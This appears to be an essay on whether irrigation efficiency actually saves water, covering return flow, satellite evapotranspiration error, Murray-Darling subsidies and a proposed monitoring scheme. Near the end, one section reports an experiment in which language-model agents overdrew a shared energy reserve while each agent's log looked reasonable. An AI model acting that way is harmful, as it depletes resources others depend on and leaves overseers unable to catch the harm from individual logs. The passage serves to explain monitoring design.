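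Serra-Wittling, Molle and Cheviron (2019), in *Plot level assessment of irrigation water savings*, note that the European Commission pays farmers to invest in water-saving equipment although little is known about how much water it actually saves on individual plots.

The Irrigazette article proposes three reforms for EU farm policy after 2027: requiring working meters before any payment, setting water budgets for overused basins, and paying for verified cuts in consumption. The basin budgets address the right quantity. The payments would rely on farm meters for evidence, but meters record withdrawals rather than consumption, so officials could pay for the apparent savings that the reform is supposed to exclude.

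The article's model is a scheduling service in Emilia-Romagna, Italy, which advises more than 40,000 farms and saved over 50 million cubic metres of water between 2007 and 2013. The article does not specify whether this saving was in water withdrawn or water consumed.

### A wider test

The Bengaluru project, with about 70 farmers on 80 hectares, can illustrate a better design. The evaluators would first list everyone whose water could change, including the farmers, neighbours with wells, and the people who depend on the TG Halli reservoir, which is connected to the farms' water supply. According to Far Eastern Agriculture's *Saving water with drip irrigation projects*, the reservoir also supplies Amazon's own facilities. Before collecting data, the evaluators would write down what counts as a loss for each group, so that nobody could choose the most flattering measure afterwards.

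The evaluators would then follow the farmers rather than the 80 hectares. A farmer might use the saved water on rented land, grow a second crop in the dry season, replace gourds with fruit trees or sell water to a neighbour. In the Andhra Pradesh trial, researchers detected water moving to adjacent plots because they looked beyond the plots with drip lines.

Measurements at three levels would answer different questions:

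| Level | What to record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Field | Withdrawal, yield, evapotranspiration | Whether the equipment works, and whether the crop consumes more |
| Farm | All irrigated land, crops in each season, water passed to others | Whether the farmer used the saved water elsewhere |
| Basin | Depletion, water table, river and reservoir levels | Whether other people gained or lost water |

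An evaluation's boundary should follow the physical limits of the water system. The International Water Management Institute (IWMI) advises evaluators to choose physically appropriate boundaries and a scale that suits their purpose. Its accounting framework includes deliveries from canals and rivers, rainfall, evapotranspiration from crops and other surfaces, runoff, and the net flow to groundwater. Inflows must equal outflows plus any change in storage, so a large gap shows that the evaluators have missed or mismeasured something. If they drew the boundary around an administrative district that covered half an aquifer, they would have to guess how much water crossed it underground.

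Random assignment would help separate the effect of the equipment from the plans of the farmers who choose it, but assigning equipment farm by farm can bias the comparison when farms share water. Suppose conversion raises a farm's income by $20 an acre, while the loss of seepage lowers an unconverted neighbour's income by $10 an acre. Comparing the two farms gives a benefit of $30 an acre, because the neighbour's loss is counted as part of the gain from conversion. If half the farms convert, average income rises by only $5 an acre.

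Evaluators can avoid this by assigning whole groups of farms that share a canal or part of an aquifer. Every farmer would get the offer in some groups, and nobody would in others. A third set, in which only some farmers got it, would show whether the effect changes as adoption spreads. Pérez-Blanco and colleagues expect it to, because farmers who lose return flow when a neighbour upgrades have a reason to upgrade too.

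The evaluation also has to last long enough for farmers to change their investments. One season can be enough to test whether drip lines maintain tomato yields, but a farmer may wait several years before trusting the new water supply enough to plant an orchard. Amazon looks for projects whose benefits last at least ten years, which would also be a sensible period for tracking their effects.

The comparison should keep its original baseline for the whole period. Stewart and colleagues recalculate theirs every few years so that a project doesn't earn credit indefinitely for an old improvement. But if the new baseline includes years after the conversion, any land the farmer has added by then will look like normal practice.

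### What a wide boundary costs

Each step outwards brings in more causes that the evaluators do not control, such as droughts, crop prices and changes in water policy, and makes the effect harder to detect. Suppose the 10,000-hectare district in the earlier example accounts for a twentieth of its basin's depletion. The extra 4.3 million cubic metres would raise the basin's total by about 0.7%. If weather typically moves that total by 10% from year to year, a simple before-and-after comparison would need about 1,800 years of records on each side to distinguish the change from chance.

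Comparing groups of farms is more practical but still expensive, because farms in a group share the same weather, soil and markets. With m farms in each group, and a share ρ of the variation in results lying between groups, the number of farms needed grows by a factor of:

- 1 + (m − 1)ρ

If each group has 70 farms and ρ is 0.1, the factor is 7.9. A trial with 1,400 farms in 20 groups would then provide about as much information as 177 unrelated farms. Evaluators therefore gain more from adding groups than from adding farms to each group.

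Delay is a particular problem for software because a supplier may replace a controller's program several times during a ten-year trial, and the final result would then apply to a product no longer sold. The trial may still show how farmers respond to saving water, since they have much the same reasons to expand irrigation whichever version of the program saved it.

A narrow boundary is enough for some purposes. A field trial can show whether a controller keeps a crop healthy. It can also give a fair estimate of the basin's gain where the drainage runs into the sea and an enforced rule stops the farmer from using the saved water elsewhere. In other places, evaluators can combine precise field measurements with a record of each farm's land and crops, then use a water balance to calculate the effect on the basin. This is much faster than waiting for the change to appear at a river gauge, but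 the result depends on the value they use for r.

A claim should not go beyond the boundary of its evidence. With a year of meter readings and a good comparison group, Amazon could fairly report that the farmers near Bengaluru had withdrawn 175 million litres less water. To report that it had returned this water to communities, Amazon would also have to show that the farmers had not used the water elsewhere and that nobody had depended on the seepage.

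## What has to be monitored, and can it be measured well enough?

Amazon would need more than pump meters to show that drip irrigation near Bengaluru had left more water for other people. No single instrument measures depletion, so a basin manager has to combine several.

| Quantity | Instrument | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Flow meter on a well or canal intake | Where the water goes next; wells without meters |
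| Crop consumption and other evaporation | Satellite estimate of evapotranspiration, minus the part that rain supplied | Whether the water came from a river or an aquifer |
| Water in storage | Observation wells; satellites that detect small changes in gravity as water moves | Wells sample single points; gravity satellites see only large regions |
| Irrigated area and crops | Satellite and aerial images | How much water each field received |

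Return flow can't be measured directly at this scale, so analysts usually calculate it as withdrawal minus evaporation. In the worked example, the farm withdraws 100 units, of which 65 evaporate and 35 return, assuming all permanent losses are evaporation. A 10% error in the evaporation estimate changes the calculated return flow by 6.5 units, or 19%. After the upgrade, with crop consumption unchanged, 60.8 units evaporate and 5.8 return, so a 10% error in evaporation, about 6.1 units, is larger than the entire return flow.

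### Evapotranspiration from space

A satellite cannot see vapour leaving a leaf, but it can measure how warm and how green the ground is. Evaporation cools a surface, so cool ground with dense vegetation is usually transpiring heavily, as NASA's *OpenET study helps water managers and farmers put Landsat to work* explains. Most of the models behind these estimates turn this into an energy budget:

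- energy used for evaporation = net radiation − heat that warms the air − heat that warms the soil

Net radiation is the energy the ground absorbs minus what it radiates away. Suppose it comes to 16 megajoules per square metre in a day, of which 3 warm the air, 1 warms the soil and the other 12 evaporate water. Evaporating one millimetre takes about 2.45 megajoules, so the field loses 4.9 mm. If a small error in surface temperature led the model to estimate that 4 megajoules warmed the air instead of 3, the estimated loss would drop to 4.5 mm.

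Landsat satellites pass over a field only every 8 to 16 days, and clouds hide the field on some passes. *GEE-DisALEXI* (Yang, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that uses the day's sunlight to scale each snapshot up to a daily total of water use, then interpolates between clear passes. It is one of six models in OpenET, a free service that averages their results after discarding outliers. By December 2025, OpenET covered 48 US states in squares 30 metres wide (Maven's Notebook, *OpenET expands satellite-based water use data across 48 states*, 2025).

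Zipper, Kastens and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating irrigation water use from remotely sensed evapotranspiration data*, tested how well OpenET data can be used to estimate the amount of irrigation. They used farmers' records from 43 fields, nearly all in Kansas, and well meters in Sheridan 6, the area with the pumping cap. The next table shows their results alongside tests of the evapotranspiration estimates themselves.

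| Estimate | Checked against | Error | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evapotranspiration on cropland over a growing season (OpenET) | Instruments on the ground | 13% on average; 2% too low overall | Zipper and colleagues, citing an earlier evaluation |
| Evapotranspiration on cropland over a month (one model) | Instruments on the ground | 16.8% on average | Yang and colleagues |
| Yearly evapotranspiration across more than 500 river basins (one model) | Rain minus river flow | 0.36% too low overall | Yang and colleagues |
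| Yearly irrigation on single fields (OpenET) | Farm records | 81 mm on average; 4.9% too high overall | Zipper and colleagues |
| Yearly irrigation across Sheridan 6 (OpenET) | Well meters | 55% too high overall | Zipper and colleagues |

The 0.36% is impressive, but it doesn't cover the basins that matter most here. The test assumes that rain either evaporates or flows down the river, so Yang and colleagues excluded basins where evapotranspiration exceeded rainfall by more than 10%. Heavy pumping from an aquifer can push evapotranspiration above that limit.

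Sheridan 6 shows how a good estimate of evapotranspiration can give a poor estimate of irrigation. Subtracting rain from evapotranspiration to estimate irrigation increases the percentage error. If a field evaporates 600 mm and half of that came from rain, a 10% error in the total becomes a 20% error in the irrigation. The overestimate in Sheridan 6 was largest in dry years, probably in part because crops were using water that the soil had stored from wetter ones. Zipper and colleagues used the meter data to build a correction based on each year's rainfall, which removed the overall bias and cut the average error by about 90%. However, they tested the correction on the same five years they used to fit it, so it might be less accurate in other years.

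Ji, Senay and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating agricultural irrigation water consumption for the High Plains aquifer region*, found a gap in the other direction, with a satellite estimate of irrigation water consumed in western Kansas that was 74% of measured withdrawals. They attribute most of the difference to losses in the irrigation system. The two studies cover different areas and treat rain differently, so they don't contradict each other outright. But return flow calculated from one uncorrected estimate could be either large and positive or negative.

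Satellite estimates of evapotranspiration may also understate how much it varies from year to year. *Leading Satellite-Based Evapotranspiration Products Insufficiently Capture Interannual Variability* (2025) compared OpenET and another product with water balances for nine river basins in the western United States, using gravity satellites to measure water storage. Both products understated the variation by more than 60% on average.

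### Detecting a 6.4% saving

In the worked example, the upgrade with unchanged crop consumption cuts depletion by 6.4%, from 65 units to 60.8. Satellites can detect this saving only if the saved water previously evaporated. If the farm's permanent losses previously drained into a salty aquifer, evapotranspiration is 60 units both before and after the upgrade, so satellites cannot detect the saving.

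Suppose the losses did evaporate. An average error of 13% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 16%, if errors follow a bell curve. Comparing one season before the upgrade with one season after involves two such errors. For n fields with independent errors, plus a shift b that affects every field alike:

- typical error in the measured change = √(2 × 16² ÷ n + b²)

| Fields measured | No shared shift | Shared shift of 7 percentage points |
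|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 23.7% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 7.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 7.0% |

A 6.4% saving on one field is too small to distinguish from noise. If nothing, such as the weather, shifted the results on all fields at once, about 100 converted fields would give an 80% chance of detecting the saving. Removing the effect of the weather by comparing converted with unconverted fields would take about 200 fields in each group. Harm can be easier to detect than a saving. If withdrawal falls by a fifth and depletion rises by 12%, fewer than 30 converted fields would be enough to detect the harm, before allowing for the weather.

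Adding more fields does not correct a shift in measurement error that they all share. If the model's estimates are 7% too high after the upgrade but not before, 60.8 units appear as 65.1 and the saving disappears. A constant bias is less of a problem. If the estimates were always 5% too low, they would fall from 61.8 to 57.8, which is still a 6.4% saving.

Bias is therefore dangerous when it changes with the irrigation equipment. Drip lines leave hot, dry soil between cool plants, and a model that averages the two within one square could introduce an error that wasn't there when the field was flooded. Comparing converted fields with unconverted ones would remove a shift caused by a dry year, but it would not remove this error, which only ground measurements on both kinds of field could correct.

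### One farm or a whole basin?

By the same arithmetic, satellite estimates are much more reliable for a district than for a single farm. Suppose a regulator limits each farm's depletion and fines any farmer whose satellite estimate is more than 10% over the limit. With a standard deviation of 16%, about 27% of farms exactly at the limit would be fined in any one year. To reduce that to 2.5%, the regulator would have to tolerate estimates up to 31% over the limit. A farm that actually exceeded its limit by 20% would then escape a fine about 70% of the time.

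The Oregon Water Resources Department takes a similar position in *Statewide ET Project and Remotely Sensed ET Data* (2025). It accepts satellite data for basin studies and water budgets, but will not rely on them alone to act during the season, decide whether someone has used a water right, or measure the water applied to one or a few fields when high accuracy matters. It estimates the uncertainty in irrigation water consumed at 10% to 30% and says many errors "presumably cancel" over large areas, though this depends on the errors being independent.

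Meters are better suited to enforcement, but their owners have a reason to tamper with them. Kansas inspects meters for accuracy and has strong penalties for falsifying readings or drilling illegal wells. Uncorrected satellite estimates would have been an unreliable check on the meters in Sheridan 6. Over several years, a field cannot evaporate much more irrigation water than its wells supplied, so a much higher satellite estimate would suggest that the meter readings were too low. Almost every irrigator in the district would have been suspected on that basis, because the satellite estimate was 55% higher than the metered amount, even though Zipper and colleagues have good reason to trust the meters there.

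Outside Kansas, metered records of irrigation are rare. Images can help find unreported irrigation, but they produce many false positives. Rossi and colleagues, in EGU's *Irrigation estimate and management from remote sensing and agro-hydrological modelling* (2026), used radar to detect irrigated fields in southern Italy with about 80% accuracy early in the season. Suppose a regulator checks 1,000 fields that should be dry, 50 of which are secretly irrigated. A method that correctly classifies 80% of both irrigated and dry fields would flag 40 of the 50, along with 190 dry fields. An inspector could use that list to choose which fields to visit, but it would be a poor basis for fines because most of the flagged fields are not irrigated.

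People may agree that a field used water but dispute where it came from. A field may draw on a canal, a well or both, and *Field-Scale Irrigation Source Attribution* (Waqar and Marston, 2026) reports that the source is harder to identify where farms mix the two. It is also difficult to link a known well to the fields it irrigates. In Sheridan 6, the irrigated area that farmers reported agreed with the mapped area to within 10% in only 321 of 680 comparisons.

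Water storage and land use need to be monitored alongside evapotranspiration, as drought in California shows. Zhang, Berrocal and colleagues (2026), in *Similar evapotranspiration responses mask contrasting modes of water access during drought*, found that water use on active cropland still tended to rise with atmospheric demand in severe drought. Monitoring only active fields would miss the increase in the share of cropland lying fallow, from 10.5% to 13.3%, and would not show where the water came from. In the Central Valley, groundwater can supply two thirds or more of irrigation in a drought, so evapotranspiration can stay steady while aquifer levels fall.

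Observation wells record the fall in the water table directly, but seepage reaches the water table slowly. Managers who wait for the fall to appear will therefore act late, and if they check too soon, they may conclude that the upgrade did no harm.

### The Murray-Darling dispute

Australia spent heavily on irrigation upgrades in the Murray-Darling Basin, its largest river system, before anyone had measured their effect on return flow. By 2019 the government had paid about $3.5 billion in subsidies. In exchange, irrigators gave up rights to take water so that more would stay in the rivers. The government estimated the gain at about 700 billion litres a year.

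Williams and Grafton (2019), in *Missing in action*, argued that the true gain could be a tenth of that. Their calculation is:

- net gain to rivers = total saving × (share handed over × share of entitlements normally used − F)

F is the part of the saving that came from recoverable return flow. They assumed that irrigators had saved 1,400 gigalitres and handed over half of that, and that irrigators normally use 80% of their entitlements.

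| F | Net gain (gigalitres a year) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 560 |
| 0.2 | 280 |
| 0.35 (their middle estimate) | 70 |
| 0.5 | −140 |

The middle estimate is 630 gigalitres below the official figure. Return flow accounts for 490 gigalitres of the difference. The other 140 arises because, on average, a fifth of the water the government acquired was water that irrigators had not been using.

In a review commissioned by the Murray-Darling Basin Authority, Wang, Walker and Horne (2018) estimated the loss of return flow at 121 gigalitres a year, with a range of 90 to 150. Writing for SBS, they described the review as the first attempt to assess return flows across the basin from data on individual projects. They put the loss at 16% of the water recovered for the environment. On a University of Melbourne page, they concluded that the projects had achieved 85% of their 750-gigalitre target.

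The two estimates of lost return flow, 490 and 121, differ by a factor of four, largely because they assume different shares of a change in seepage to groundwater reach the rivers. The reviewers assumed only 20% to 30%, while Williams and Grafton assumed that all of it does eventually. They argue that if so little seepage reached the rivers, groundwater would be building up, and basin-wide records show no such trend. This is a good objection, but pumping or evaporation from shallow groundwater could also remove the water. The weak point in their own estimate is F, which they took from a few studies in Australia and Turkey with values from 0.1 to 0.8. They also could not reproduce the reviewers' figure, because the information behind some of its assumptions was not public.

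*Expert review of return flows gives greater assurance to Basin Plan rollout*, a defence of the government's plan in The Mandarin, points out that 120 gigalitres is about 1% of the water that users may take in an average year. That is the right comparison for judging the danger to the basin, but the subsidies are better judged against the water they recovered. Even the lower estimate of the loss is about a sixth of that amount.

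Later research has not resolved the uncertainty about return flows. Walker, Horne and colleagues, in *Assessing the Impact of Irrigation Efficiency Projects on Return Flows*, re-examined the problem in the south-eastern part of the basin. Williams, Colloff and colleagues, in *The three-infrastructures framework and water risks in the Murray-Darling Basin, Australia*, still count rising efficiency among the main risks because nobody has adequately quantified its effect on return flows. The water economist Lin Crase told Crikey that the authority had exposed widespread breaches of the rules on water that meters can record, but that Australia had done too little to measure return flows. The official figure of 700 implies no loss of return flows, but both sides agree that there is some loss.

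### When every log looks correct

Automated controllers across a basin would produce excellent records of soil moisture and pumping. An auditor could check every entry, find that the soil was moist and pumping had fallen, and still miss a rise in depletion.

In the 2026 experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, four language-model agents overdrew a shared energy reserve. A request for power to cover a shortfall would look reasonable in any one agent's log. The overdraw is visible only when someone adds up the four agents' requests and compares the total with the rate at which the reserve renews itself. Nobody in the experiment was responsible for limiting that total. The study shows that checking agents one at a time would have missed the cause, but it did not test whether a monitor would have saved the reserve.

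Deployed agents can also share errors, as satellite estimates do. If 10,000 farms run the same program and it underestimates drainage, the average of their logs will be precise but wrong. The shared resource therefore has to be measured independently of the agents, such as with a river gauge or a count of what remains in the reserve. This is easier in some digital systems than in a basin, because the operator of a shared server can count every request. Harm outside the server, such as traffic on a quiet street, still has to be measured separately.

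Measuring the total also achieves little unless whoever has the result can change what the agents do. A software supplier can update its own controllers but has no authority over a rival's, and a research group that detects a falling water table cannot make anyone pump less.

### A workable scheme

For a district where 500 fields are about to get automated controllers, a monitoring scheme could look like this.

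| Part | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Irrigation water evaporated each year across all farmland, including new and idle fields, read alongside metered withdrawals and the water table |
| Baseline | The average of the five years before the controllers arrive, adjusted for changes since then in a similar district without them |
| Threshold | Investigate at 5% above the baseline; act at 10% |
| Responsible body | A water authority with legal power to reduce withdrawals, using estimates from a separate organisation |
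| Response | Check meters, crops and irrigated area; if the rise is real, lower every farm's metered allowance |

The thresholds follow from the measurement errors. Across 500 fields, random error in the measured change is about 1%. If calibration against a sample of metered farms reduces the shared error to 3%, the combined error would be about 3.2%. The authority would open a needless investigation in about 6% of years and almost never cut allowances by mistake. A true rise of 12% would cross the upper threshold about three times in four. A true rise of 4% would cross the lower threshold only about four times in ten, so the scheme would be slow to detect small losses. If the shared error were 7%, needless investigations would occur in about one year in four, so the ground measurements are worth paying for before the controllers are installed.

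The measurement should be independent of the authority, because an authority that promoted the controllers has a stake in the result. The indicator does not include drainage to salty ground or the sea, so a district with a lot of such drainage would have to measure it separately.

The authority would use satellites to assess the district as a whole and meters to enforce its response on each farm. In the worked example, lowering the allowance from 80 units to 71.2 would bring depletion back to 65. Suppliers could send the new allowance to every controller on the same day, but the authority should check compliance from the meter, not from the controller's log. If the water table is still falling faster than the accounts imply after several years, the authority has probably misjudged how much water returns and should revise the allowance again.
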